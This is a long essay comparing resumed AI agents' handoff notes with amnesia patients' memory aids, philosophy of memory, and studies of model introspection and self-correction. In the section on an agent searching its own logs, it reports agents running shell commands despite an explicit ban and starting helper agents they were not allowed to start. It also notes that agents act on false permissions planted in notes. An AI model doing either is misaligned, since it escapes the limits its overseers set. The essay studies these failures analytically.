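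Finally, the conviction that an entry is false might come from the user. If the user says, "You never ran those tests", an agent that tends to agree with people may disown a true entry without any such conviction of its own. Wearing, by contrast, kept his conviction even though his wife, whom he loved and trusted, was telling him the truth.

The fourth premise depends on how the agent reasons about a conflict. If it reruns the tests and three fail, the natural explanation is that the code has changed since the note, so it need not deny having run them before. An agent can consider several such explanations before answering without losing anything from its context window, whereas Wearing had only seconds before he forgot. A resumed agent is therefore probably more like the patients who make plausible guesses than like Wearing. Exceptions should come from particular false beliefs and should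 disappear when somebody corrects those beliefs, for instance with a sentence explaining that earlier tool calls are no longer visible.

### Words that a model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes an experiment in which a model disowned words that appeared as its own answers. The model read a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and had to name the first word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically said it was an accident and offered a word that suited the painting better.

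Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added the pattern of activations that represents bread in the model to its activations for the text before the answer. The model now tended to accept "bread" as what it had meant, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have this effect.

The visible text was the same in both versions, so the model can't have based its answer on the text alone. Lindsey concludes that it checked the word against its earlier activations, which carry something like an intention to say a particular thing. A more modest explanation is that the added pattern may have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, and the model judged only whether the word fitted. That judgment would also draw on earlier activations, but it wouldn't require the model to track its intentions.

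In the first version, the model's denial was correct because Lindsey had chosen the word. In the second, the model mistakenly took responsibility for the word, much like the people in the choice-blindness experiments who explained why they had picked a face they had actually rejected. The experiment shows that a model's answer about its own words can depend on activations that no user can see, and that changing them can make the answer wrong, but it doesn't show a model disowning something it did.

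Lindsey also emphasizes that these abilities are unreliable. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 detected an idea he had inserted into its activations only about 20% of the time. The models tested are now more than a year old. Researchers outside Anthropic can run the same test on open models, whose activations they can read and change.

If a resumed agent used the same check as Lindsey's model, it might attribute a true line that it wrote before the reset to someone else. When the shop agent first wrote line 1, its context window held the test command and the output, and the activations for that text made "all 48 passed" a natural continuation. The resumed agent reads the line after a system prompt and perhaps some instruction files. It computes new activations from these, and nothing in them leads to the number 48. The perplexity test by Ardoin and colleagues failed in a similar way without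 the original article.

But a handoff note usually fits its context much better than "bread" fits after a sentence about a painting. Line 1 and line 5, the line about the backup that someone else wrote, both fit a job on an online shop. If the check measures only how well the words fit, the agent would accept both lines and reject any surprising line, whoever wrote it.

One could test this by giving resumed agents true and false entries about their own earlier actions, some ordinary and some surprising, and asking about each one. Half the agents would also learn that a reset had removed their earlier tool calls. This information should reduce the denials if Wearing's kind of reasoning causes them. If surprise causes them, the information should make little difference, and the agents should deny surprising true entries about as often as surprising false ones.

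### What the agent should answer about line 1

Suppose the user asks the shop agent, "Did you run the checkout tests?" The agent did run them, and only line 1 survives. The agent could give several answers.

| Answer | Is it accurate? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "No, I never ran them." | No | The user distrusts a true record |
| "Yes, I remember them passing." | No, because it remembers nothing | The user trusts the result more than the evidence justifies |
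| "I have no record of running this." | Only if "record" means the test output | The user may take it as a denial |
| "My notes record 48 passes, but I no longer have the output." | Yes | The user can decide whether to ask for a new run |

The third answer would be entirely accurate if line 1 had never been in the notes and the agent had no log to consult. It would describe what the agent has and leave open what happened. "I never ran them" is a claim about what happened, and the agent would need something like a complete log of commands to support it.

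Line 1 gives the agent a record, although a thin one. The code may have changed since then, so the agent can reasonably decline to vouch for the result without denying that it ran the tests. It should say which of the two it means.

Wrongly disowning a note about tests does little harm, because the agent will probably run them again. The mistake is more harmful when an action can't safely be repeated. Suppose the notes include "Refunded order 1182". An agent that disowns this line may refund the customer twice, and one that accepts it without checking may leave a customer unpaid if the refund failed. The agent can check the payment system's records to find out whether the refund went through, without having to judge who wrote the note.

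A denial can also do lasting damage if the agent edits its notes to match. Sacks could still quote entries that Wearing had crossed out, but if the agent deletes line 1, it won't know in the next session that the line existed. If it writes "Checkout tests never run" instead, later summaries may repeat the false statement. Leaving the old line and adding a dated one, such as "4 March: reran the checkout tests, 3 of 48 now fail," is safer. Line 1 remains a correct account of the first run, and anyone looking for the cause of the failures can see that the code passed before.

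## How people with amnesia learn to rely on notebooks and other aids

Clive Wearing had a diary by his bed and could read it without difficulty, but it helped him little. Other people with severe amnesia use a notebook to manage much of their daily lives.

A memory aid is an external record or device, such as a notebook, pager or camera, that does some of the work of memory. Suppose a woman with amnesia writes down a dentist appointment in her notebook. To keep the appointment, she must remember to look in the notebook, find the entry, understand it and believe it. She may forget that she owns a notebook, or fail to find the entry because she wrote it on a loose page at the back. She may have written only "D. Thurs", which she no longer understands, or she might not believe the entry because she feels sure that she went last week.

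Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022) add in *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments after brain injury, that people must first know their memory is poor, or they have no reason to use an aid. Judd's *Memory Compensations*, a checklist for clinicians, includes more basic questions, such as whether the aid fits in a pocket and whether the person can hear the alarm.

### Training someone to use a notebook

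In 1989 Sohlberg and Mateer proposed that therapists teach notebook use in three stages. Bergquist (2020), a neuropsychologist at the Mayo Clinic, gives the goal of each stage in his teaching slides.

- **Acquisition.** The patient learns the name, purpose and use of each section, such as the daily schedule, the list of things to do and the log of past events.
- **Application.** The patient uses the notebook for practical tasks in the clinic, with cues and feedback from the therapist.
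- **Adaptation.** The patient uses it in everyday settings, still with feedback, and updates it.

A patient may name every section of the notebook but never write in it. Another may use the notebook well in the clinic but leave it in a drawer at home. Gopi and colleagues note that patients often manage a strategy when someone instructs them during a session, but have more trouble using it on their own.

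Sohlberg and Mateer described a 19-year-old with profound memory problems who went through all three stages. After six months of intensive training, he used the notebook independently, needed little help with everyday tasks and got more done at work, though his memory was as bad as before. This is only one case, but it shows how much training a person can need to use a notebook well.

A man known as J.C. developed his own system over a much longer time. He was 20 when an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, burst in his brain. When he entered rehabilitation, he couldn't remember anything from one minute to the next. Over the next ten years he built and refined a sophisticated set of external aids. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) traces the system's history using notes that J.C., his aunt and his psychologist kept during those years. J.C. co-wrote the paper, which relies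 partly on records he couldn't remember making.

J.C. may not be typical. In *A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour*, Wilson (1996) used a long-term follow-up study to show that age, the severity of the memory impairment and any other cognitive problems help predict how people fare. J.C. was young, and successful patients are probably more likely to become case studies.

### Why people with amnesia repeat early mistakes

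For the acquisition stage, Bergquist recommends errorless learning, in which the therapist tries to prevent mistakes instead of correcting them afterwards. Baddeley and Wilson tested this method in 1994 on people with severe memory impairments, healthy older adults and healthy young adults. In one condition, participants saw the first letters of a word, such as BR, and guessed the rest. In the other, the experimenters gave them the full word, BREAD, immediately after the first letters, so they could not guess wrong. Everyone did several rounds of learning and testing in both conditions. According to Gopi and colleagues, all three groups learned better without guessing, and the people with memory impairments benefited most.

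The usual explanation is that severe amnesia damages conscious recollection but largely spares implicit memory, which lets past experience affect what people do without their recalling it. Suppose an experimenter shows a man with amnesia the letters BR. He guesses BROWN, and the experimenter tells him that the answer is BREAD. A healthy person would remember the correction. The man forgets it, but having said BROWN makes that word more likely to come to mind the next time he sees BR. Because he doesn't remember that it was wrong, he repeats the mistake, which makes it still more likely to come back.

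Later studies found that errorless learning also helps people with memory impairments learn word lists, learn the names of objects and people, and match names with faces. It can also help them remember to do something when a particular event occurs. But it is slow, since patients may have to learn one item at a time over many trials. Therapists also rarely manage to prevent every mistake, so some researchers prefer to call the method "error-reducing".

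It is less clear how well such learning carries over to daily life. Glisky and colleagues taught patients computer terms with a related method, vanishing cues, in which the experimenter shows the whole word and then removes its letters one at a time. The patients learned the terms, but when the experimenters reworded the definitions, the patients produced far fewer terms without letter cues than healthy participants did. They may have learned which word went with a particular sentence without learning much about what the word meant. Hunkin and Parkin later found no advantage for vanishing cues over ordinary guessing and correction.

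### Reminders that arrive without being asked for

Even a well-trained patient can forget to open her notebook. NeuroPage avoids this problem by sending messages at set times to a pager, which makes a sound or vibrates. Somebody else programs the messages, so the patient has little to learn.

A trial first reported in 2001 tested NeuroPage, a paging system that sends reminders, on 143 people aged 8 to 83, most of whom had had a head injury or a stroke. After a two-week baseline, one group had a pager for seven weeks and then returned it, while the other group waited seven weeks for theirs. More than 80% of those who completed the trial carried out significantly more of their everyday tasks with the pager than at baseline. *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) gives the results for the 63 participants with traumatic head injuries. Each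 had chosen the tasks they needed reminders for, and the table shows the percentage they carried out.

| Group | Baseline | End of first seven weeks | End of second seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47.1% | 71.8% (with pager) | 67.2% (pager returned) |
| Waiting list first | 47.9% | 49.1% (still waiting) | 73.6% (with pager) |

At the end of the first seven weeks, the people with pagers were completing almost 23 percentage points more of their tasks than those still waiting for one. The pager users kept most of the improvement after they gave the pagers back, perhaps because the tasks had become routine.

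*Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) reports that the pager also helped the 36 participants who had had strokes, but that they returned to their baseline once it was gone. They were older and more recently injured than the head-injury group, and had poorer executive function, the set of abilities people use to plan and control what they do. Among the people with head injuries, those with poorer executive function also kept less of the benefit.

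The participants knew whether they had a pager, which may have affected how hard they tried. Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis*, dealt with this by sending news or sports messages in the control condition instead of reminders. Their 38 participants forgot 9% of the items in their daily diaries with NeuroPage and 31% with the other messages. But the two conditions didn't differ on a questionnaire about everyday memory. NeuroPage seems to help people do the things it reminds them of, without making them less forgetful in general.

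Phones have since taken over most of what pagers did, but the trials are still small. In *AppReminders*, a pilot to test whether a full trial was feasible, Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 29 people with brain injuries to one of two reminder apps, and only 21 attended a session on how to use them. Phones also have the advantage of being ordinary. *Google Calendar* describes a man with severe memory problems who had refused other aids because he felt they might stigmatize him, but who tried an online calendar with his mobile phone.

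The largest recent trial found no benefit from memory aids. In *Dementia Early-Stage Cognitive Aids New Trial (DESCANT) of memory aids and guidance*, Clarkson, Pitts and colleagues (2022) randomized 468 people with mild to moderate dementia. Half received usual care and a general guide to dementia. The others also received aids such as a whiteboard, a calendar and a clock showing the date, along with advice from a trained worker over about four weeks. Six months later, the two groups were about equally dependent on others in daily life.

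This doesn't contradict the NeuroPage results. Dementia gets worse with time, and many people in the comparison group may already have had a calendar at home. Most of the aids also worked only if the person remembered to look at them. Sohlberg and Mateer's patient trained intensively for six months, while these participants usually had two home visits with up to two shorter sessions in between.

### A camera instead of a diary

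A notebook contains only what its owner thought to write down, whereas SenseCam, a small wearable camera developed by Microsoft Research, automatically takes several hundred pictures a day. Its first well-known user was Mrs. B, who had lost most of her memory of her own life to a brain infection in 2002. MIT Technology Review's *A Camera to Help Dementia Patients* (2007) reports that she normally recalled about 2% of the previous week's events, but after reviewing the camera's pictures she could recall 80% of events six weeks after they happened.

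Berry, Hampshire and colleagues, in *The Neural Basis of Effective Memory Therapy*, later had her review one event from pictures and another from a written diary, then tested her in a brain scanner. According to *A Memorable Device*, a journalist's account, she recognized about 90% of the images from the event she had reviewed in pictures and about 50% from the other. It also reports that brain regions associated with autobiographical memory were more active for the first event. Studying pictures is an advantage on a test that uses pictures, so the recognition scores alone don't show that she remembered more of the event itself.

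In *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, Browne, Berry and colleagues tested another patient, who had difficulty retrieving memories. For two weeks, the patient reviewed some events in pictures and others in a diary. Six months later, the patient recalled twice as many details of the events reviewed in pictures as of those reviewed in the diary. This is better evidence of remembering, because the patient had to recall the details. But each of these studies had one participant, and both participants may have had more memory left to revive than the most severely amnesic people do.

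Pictures can also be used to check what someone believes. *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* points out that experimenters can't verify what patients write in a diary, so patients who use one to practice their memories may be rehearsing false ones. A camera avoids this problem but produces far more material than anyone wants to look through. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data*, a review of such recordings, says their main challenge is processing so much data.

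An agent's full transcript is like the camera's pictures, and its handoff note is like the diary. The transcript records what happened whether or not the model judged it important, but it is too long to reread each time the agent resumes work. The pictures seem to have revived memories for Mrs. B, but reading a transcript can't do that for an agent, which can use it only as evidence.

### Which of these problems an agent has

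An agent's software can put its notes in the context window before the model does anything. This solves the notebook's first problem more completely than NeuroPage does, because a patient can ignore a pager. The problem returns when the agent must choose to open the store that holds its notes, as it did for the agent that never opened Saha's store.

In two other runs, Saha's software delivered the same notes automatically. One agent requested the full text of all three listed notes within seconds, and later replaced a warning that its own work had made obsolete. The other searched its memory about 17 seconds after it started. So delivering some notes seems to have prompted the agents to use the memory store. But the agents in all three runs completed the task, so the notes weren't essential.

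Saha's software can also attach a note to a file. In both runs, a warning about one file appeared when the agent first opened it, about 20 seconds into one run and seven minutes into the other. The software never delivered a note at the wrong moment in either run. For a person, this would be like a label on the medicine cabinet, which they see only when they are standing in front of it.

An agent can still fail to find an entry. Saha's software limited the length of the list it delivered, so it left out one of the four notes, and the agent had to work out the missing information from the code. When the list contains only titles, the agent doesn't see the facts in a note unless it asks for them.

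The software can stop working too, as a pager does when its battery runs out. Helwig recorded 78,933 runs of the small programs that maintain his agent's memory. Only 85 failed, 84 of them in the first three weeks, often for ordinary reasons such as unexpected characters in a text. He worried more about failures that nobody notices, so his software now makes eleven checks at the start of each session and reports anything broken.

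Even notes that arrive on time may not affect what the agent does, as Helwig found when his agent kept proposing a subsystem that already existed. The proposals stopped after he added a rule that the agent must consult an inventory before proposing anything new, and an automatic warning not to rebuild what was already there. He can't tell which change helped, or whether something else in the project did.

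Agents also differ from patients in how they acquire habits. Sohlberg and Mateer's patient spent six months learning to use his notebook and kept the skill. A resumed agent can use a memory file as soon as it reads the instructions, but unless developers retrain the model, it keeps no habit from the previous session. If somebody deletes the instruction to consult the file, the next session may not consult it. An agent is more like the stroke patients, who returned to their baseline when they lost their pagers.

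Believing the notes was the difficult step for Wearing, but agents rarely have trouble with it. They tend to act even on notes that contain false permissions or outdated roles.

### An agent that searched its own logs

In the first run of Saha's repeated-compaction test, which had no memory software, nearly every summary left out all ten invented facts, and the rest included all ten. Each of the 138 summaries in the second run also contained either all of the facts or none. If a summary had included seven of the ten, the agent might have noticed that the list was incomplete, but a summary with none of them gave it no sign that there had been a list.

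At the end of the first run, the prompt told the agent to write the ten facts in its report. The agent searched the log files its software had saved on disk and copied all ten from there. It used 260 shell commands during the run, 38 of them to look for the facts, although the prompt for every phase had forbidden it to use the shell. Saha doesn't count its perfect score, because he was testing what survived in the summaries.

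Saha goes a little too far in describing this as an agent building the memory it had been denied. J.C. developed a system he could use every day, whereas this agent reconstructed one list when prompted, after working without the facts for most of the run. Helwig's agent is closer to J.C., since it helped build its own memory software and now maintains it under Helwig's supervision.

The agent showed that it could treat its logs as a record of its own past, which is useful, but it broke a rule to do so. The summaries may have dropped the ban between one prompt and the next, since there were 108 compactions over 18 phases, an average of six per phase. The agent may also have remembered the ban and ignored it. Either way, developers who don't provide an approved way to look things up shouldn't assume that an agent will refrain from looking.

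### A false note at every resumption

A false line in an agent's notes can have much the same effect as the wrong guess in Baddeley and Wilson's experiment. Suppose a user tells the shop agent, "No, the backup failed", and the agent apologizes but doesn't change its file. After the next reset, it reads "Backup already done" again and has no record of the correction, just as the man who said BROWN kept his wrong guess without remembering that it was wrong.

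Each time the man says BROWN, the word becomes more likely to come to mind, whereas an agent's twentieth reading of a line affects it no more than the first. Deleting the line therefore removes the agent's error, unless other notes are based on it.

Unless somebody does so, the agent may never notice the error. Rereading the notes may not help much, because the same model reads the same words each time and will probably miss the same errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent catches 10% of false notes the first time it reads them. If every false note had an independent 10% chance of being caught at each resumption, only about 12% would be left after 20 resumptions (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If the agent always catches one particular tenth of them and never catches the others, 90% will remain however many times it resumes. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between.

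Software can deliver notes reliably without ensuring that they are true. In Saha's second run, the software kept delivering the ten facts even though the last 72 summaries contained none of them. If one of the ten had been false, the software would have delivered it just as reliably.

After the invented phase numbering, including "Phase 52", entered that run's summaries, the agent looked for instructions that would explain it, though none had ever existed. It searched its transcripts 37 times and consulted its memory store nine times. It also started three helper agents, which it was not allowed to do, and twice opened the design document for Saha's memory software to look for the instructions there.

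The agent put a lot of work into checking, but it took the numbering for granted and looked only for the missing document. If it had asked whether there was a Phase 52 at all, it might have found the answer in the prompt, if the prompt was still in its context. One run with no user to correct the agent can't show how often agents get stuck like this, but it suggests that "check your notes" is too vague an instruction, and that a resumed agent should compare its plan with the original task.

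### What a corrected entry should contain

Errorless learning makes sense for a person with severe amnesia, because he may remember a wrong answer and forget the correction. An agent's notes can include wrong answers, because the agent reads each one together with its correction if both are in the same note. If the note leaves out a failed attempt, the same model may well repeat it.

Suppose the shop agent tries to speed up the checkout page by adding an index to a database table. The index makes no difference, because the delay comes from a call to the shipping company. What the agent does in the next session could depend on how much of this the note includes.

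| What the note contains | What a resumed agent may do |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the attempt | Add the index again |
| "Added an index to speed up checkout." | Assume that the problem is solved |
| "Adding an index did not speed up checkout." | Try some other change to the database |
| "Adding an index did not speed up checkout (2.1 seconds before, 2.0 after). The delay is in the call to the shipping company." | Look at the shipping call |

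The reason for the failure is the most useful part, because it also rules out similar attempts. Without it, the agent is a little like the patients who learned a word for one definition and struggled when the experimenters reworded the definition. The measurements let the agent judge whether the test was good, and a date would show whether the result might have changed.

The second note in the table is a real danger because a summarizer could easily produce it by shortening the third. The failure should therefore be in the same sentence as the attempt, preferably at the beginning. "Index did not help checkout speed" is harder to shorten into a claim of success. The correction to a false fact should also be next to the original claim, as in "Backup NOT done; an earlier note was wrong, and the backup job failed on 3 March." If the correction is in another file, the agent may load only the false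 line.

Helwig keeps decisions and dead ends in separate stores. At the end of each session, his software proposes entries from the transcript, and a reviewer accepts or rejects them. The reviewer is usually the agent, with a human checking its work in batches. Reviewers accepted only 47 of 186 proposed dead ends and 59 of 154 proposed decisions. Helwig rejects so many because people skim a list that is mostly irrelevant, and he suspects that agents do too. The agent also keeps a log for each strand of work, adding an entry at every decision and never rewriting an old one. When it resumes work, it reads the end of the log first, so it should see a recent correction before the claim it corrects.

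There is little evidence yet on how much such records help. In August 2026 Helwig published a plan to test this on his own project. For 14 days, his software would stop showing the agent warnings about existing subsystems but would still record when it would have shown one. He and the agent would then separately count how often the agent had started to rebuild something it already had, and compare this with the 14 days before the test. Measuring how often an agent repeats a failed fix would need a separate count.

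## Whether a note deserves more trust for being one's own

A dated correction helps only if the agent believes it over the older line. An agent that knows it wrote a note might trust the note more for that reason. Philosophers have asked similar questions about whether people should trust a notebook they rely on, or their own memory.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

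Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, since people keep their beliefs while thinking about something else. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. They say it takes "one step too many" to claim that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. Nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by her beliefs about her own memory, and Otto uses his notebook as constantly as she uses her memory.

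They also imagine a twin of Otto, identical to him from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. If a notebook can hold part of a person's beliefs, the two men believe different things even though nothing in their heads differs.

Otto's case has four features that make the argument plausible:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
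2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial but are unsure about the fourth, because people might acquire beliefs without consciously endorsing them. They leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook.

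The same question applies to line 5 of the handoff note, "Backup already done, skip the backup step". A resumed agent whose software loads its notes at the start meets the first two conditions, and the experiments with false permissions suggest that it often meets the third. When it meets all three, line 5 becomes one of its beliefs as soon as somebody adds it to the file, unless the fourth condition is also necessary.

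Meeting these conditions doesn't make a note trustworthy, because they describe when a note works as a belief, and a belief can be false. Otto's twin meets all four and still goes to the wrong street. He readily endorses what he reads, which makes the notebook useful to him but also keeps him from discovering the mistake until he gets there.

Authorship matters little in this account. Clark and Chalmers allow that one member of a close couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter could hold a regular customer's beliefs about favorite meals. They look for trust, reliance and easy access. If the fourth condition is optional, a notebook written by his sister could serve Otto as well as one he wrote himself.

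### Memory comes with its own checks

Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, objects that ordinary memory doesn't work like Otto's notebook. Inga doesn't automatically accept whatever comes to mind. She might recall an address and reject it because the memory is vague or conflicts with other things she knows. Michaelian relies on research into source monitoring and on evidence that people treat easy recall as a sign of accuracy.

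Of the four conditions, Michaelian thinks only constant access fits biological memory. People remember things they never believed, because what they store depends on how relevant it seems. At any given moment they can't retrieve much of what they have stored, and what they do retrieve may have changed since they learned it.

Michaelian then tries weaker conditions, under which a person decides whether to endorse each item but trusts at least some of them. Otto meets these too, since he decides to endorse everything. But Michaelian still denies that the notebook is a memory, because it has a different function. In his view, biological memory uses stored information to construct useful representations, including representations of possible futures. A notebook preserves entries exactly, even if its owner doesn't need them for years, so Otto has to search through outdated entries and disconnected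 facts.

Michaelian admits that any account of what memory is for will be somewhat speculative. He allows that a notebook might be part of someone's mind without being a memory, so he isn't arguing that the mind is confined to the head. His point about endorsement needs much less theory, and it is the one that matters for a reader who can't recall writing a note. Inga can check a memory by how it feels, such as whether it seems vague. When Otto reads "51st Street" in his own clear handwriting, nothing about the entry feels vague, so he would have to check it some other way.

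A resumed agent is in Otto's position, though some of its notes don't fit Michaelian's contrast well. A memory file, like a notebook, stays the same until somebody edits it. A running summary changes at every compaction, as a memory may change each time a person recalls it. But the summary is always written in finished sentences that look like a preserved record, so it may seem more stable than it is.

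### Testimony from a former self

Perhaps a note is better understood as testimony, like something one learns by taking another person's word. Some philosophers think memory itself works this way. In their view, when Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, she gains evidence that she once judged it to be there, and that judgment is evidence that it is. David James Barnett calls this the diary model and rejects it in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015).

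In Barnett's example, a detective examines the clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder. Later he reports this to the chief of police without recalling the clues. The chief has to take the detective's word for it, and the question is whether the detective is now taking his own earlier word for it too.

One argument for the diary model is that neither man can now cite a single clue. If asked why they believe Plum is guilty, both could say at best that the detective looked into it and is good at his job. Barnett's *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence* describes synchronic internalism, which seems to favor this argument. It holds that a belief's justification depends only on the person's current mental states, so the forgotten clues can't justify the detective's belief now. A stricter version counts only his current conscious states. Diachronic internalism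 also counts past mental states, which would let the clues go on supporting his belief after he had forgotten them.

Barnett's case against the diary model starts from the psychological claim that memory and a diary play different roles in a person's thinking. He argues that this difference affects what it is reasonable to believe. The detective simply still believes that it was Plum. He doesn't ordinarily reason, "I once concluded that it was Plum, and I'm usually right, so it was Plum." The chief, however, needs some view of how reliable the detective is.

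The difference matters most if the detective reasoned badly, say by ignoring the clues and blaming Plum because he disliked him. The chief, who knows only that the detective has an excellent record, could still reasonably believe him. But it seems wrong for the detective's own belief to become reasonable once he forgets how he reached it, because then people could make a prejudice reasonable by forgetting its origin. A defender of the diary model could reply that the detective was at fault when he formed the belief, but may now be doing the best he can with what he still remembers.

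This dispute is about memory, but a resumed agent has something much more like a diary. The diary model holds that memory works like testimony, as notes do. Barnett denies this of memory, but his view still allows a diary to work that way. On either view, a reader who can't recall writing a note, like the chief, has reason to believe it only insofar as the writer was reliable and in a position to know.

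Clark and Chalmers might resist this, since Otto uses his notebook without first considering how reliable he was when he wrote in it. But that describes Otto's habit without justifying it. If a friend showed him that he often copied addresses wrongly, it would be strange for him to keep trusting the addresses just because he had written them down himself.

### What kind of witness a former self is

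An agent's earlier self can be an excellent source. Before the reset, the shop agent was working on the same job and had the test output in front of it, so its authorship is a good reason to believe line 1, "Ran the checkout tests; all 48 passed." But the same agent wrote line 3, which says the report-mailer is unused, after a quick search, and the line has since lost its "probably." A stranger who had checked every scheduled job would be a better source for that claim.

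The reader may also find her former self too convincing, since a model that rereads its own note will probably miss the same errors as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of an agent's notes are true. An independent reviewer approves 80% of the true notes and 20% of the false ones. The chance that an approved note is true is then

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

A reviewer that approves every note leaves the figure at 80%. A resumed agent that only rereads its notes may be closer to this reviewer.

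### People favor the options they chose

Knowing that a decision was their own can also change what people remember about it. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) asked students to choose between two imaginary job candidates, blind dates or roommates. Each option had good and bad features. For example, one roommate was rarely in a bad mood but sometimes bragged about their parents' wealth, while the other was happy to lend out a car but left dirty laundry around the room. After 5 to 45 minutes of other tasks, the students saw most or all of the features again, mixed with new ones, and said whether each belonged to the first option, the second or neither.

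The students tended to attribute more good features to the option they had chosen, and sometimes more bad ones to the option they had rejected. Mather and colleagues calculated how far each student's answers favored one option and compared the result with the average for everyone given the same choice, so an option that looked better to everybody wouldn't count as bias. Across five groups totaling 673 students, the answers favored the chosen option by an average of 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations.

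The effect is modest. When students recognized a feature, they usually attributed it to the right option, with average accuracy between 74% and 95%. The bias was also weaker for bad features, which the students remembered better.

In three of the five groups, the bias extended to features that neither option had included. The students first saw these features in the test and can't have paid them special attention while choosing, so at least part of the bias must have arisen when they were answering. Mather and colleagues suggest that students who didn't remember where a feature belonged guessed from what they knew about their choice. They had presumably picked the better roommate, so a good feature probably belonged to that one. The choices were imaginary, so the bias doesn't seem to require strong emotions, though a wish to have chosen well might strengthen it in real life.

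If people are guessing from their choice, their answers should depend on which option they think they chose. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather found that participants who misremembered their choice favored the option they believed they had chosen over the one they had actually chosen. In a second experiment, the researchers "reminded" some participants of a choice they hadn't made, and their answers again followed the choice they believed they had made. People who defend a swapped photograph in a choice-blindness experiment similarly believe they chose something they didn't.

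A resumed agent could make this error for the same reason as a person. To make the guess, it only has to know what was chosen and assume that people, or agents, usually choose sensibly. Suppose the shop agent's notes record that it chose the mail service Alpha over Beta. They also list "cheap", "frequent outages" and "good documentation" without recording which service each applies to. If the user asks why it chose Alpha, the agent might attribute the low price to Alpha and the outages to Beta. Once it writes that answer down, the next session inherits these guesses as if they came from the original comparison.

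This prediction would be easy to test. An experimenter could give every agent the same list of features, tell half of them that they had chosen Alpha and half Beta, and check whether they attribute the good features to the service they were told they had chosen. A summarizer can prevent the problem by keeping each feature next to the name of the service it describes.

### The same mistake under different labels

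People and models may also check their own work less carefully. Language models often correct an error in someone else's text but overlook the same error in their own reasoning. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this depends on the role label attached to the error.

Researchers gave nine models up to three kinds of problem: arithmetic, puzzles about the order of five things, and multiple-choice logic questions. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems on which the model continued for two turns without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and to name and correct any errors. In the comparison conditions, before this request, they repeated the false claim verbatim as a user message, a calculator result or a memory block in a system message. The audit request was the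 same in every condition.

Each of the 12 combinations of model and problem type used 30 problems, and another model judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the claim. For six of the combinations, the table gives the percentage of replies that did.

| Model and problem type | Own reasoning only | Also a user message | Also a tool result | Also a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
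| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label produced a significant increase, and the largest increase in each was between 23 and 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the two exceptions, the models already rejected 67% and 77% of the claims without a new label, which left less room for improvement.

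With only thirty problems, each one accounts for more than three percentage points, and the gap between 77% and 93% for gpt-oss-20B comes from five problems. The experiment can show large differences, but it can't rank the labels precisely. The memory block had the largest effect in some combinations and the user message in others.

### What the controls rule out

Repeating the claim just before the audit might have helped just by drawing attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried repeating it inside the model's own reasoning. With Qwen on arithmetic, this raised explicit rejections from 17% to 23%, while the memory block raised them to 70%. Putting the claim in brackets, after the word "NOTE", or in a tag with no role raised them to between 33% and 40%.

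Telling the model to distrust itself did not have the same effect. Qwen rejected 3% of the claims when the prompt warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and none when the warning was about its arithmetic. Asking it to restate and verify its intermediate results raised the rate to 23%. User messages that began with "Wait" generally worked no better than those without it, although Tsui reported in 2025 that the word alone prompts models to correct themselves.

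One control suggests that the role label matters less than the paper's title implies. When Chen and colleagues kept each claim in a system message but replaced the word "memory" in the tag with a meaningless string of letters, Qwen rejected 30% of the claims, no more than with plain brackets. It rejected 50% when the tag was "note" and 63% when it was "retrieved". The tag's meaning therefore seems to matter at least as much as the role. All of these controls used one model and one kind of problem, so the relative importance of tag and role might differ for other models or problems.

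### Right answers that leave the mistake standing

Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. When the false claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Qwen explicitly rejected it 17% of the time but gave the right final answer 77% of the time. Llama never explicitly rejected it and was still right 70% of the time. Changing the label made no significant difference to either model's final answers. With the memory block, Llama rejected 87% of the claims but was right only 57% of the time, though the drop from 70% could be due to chance.

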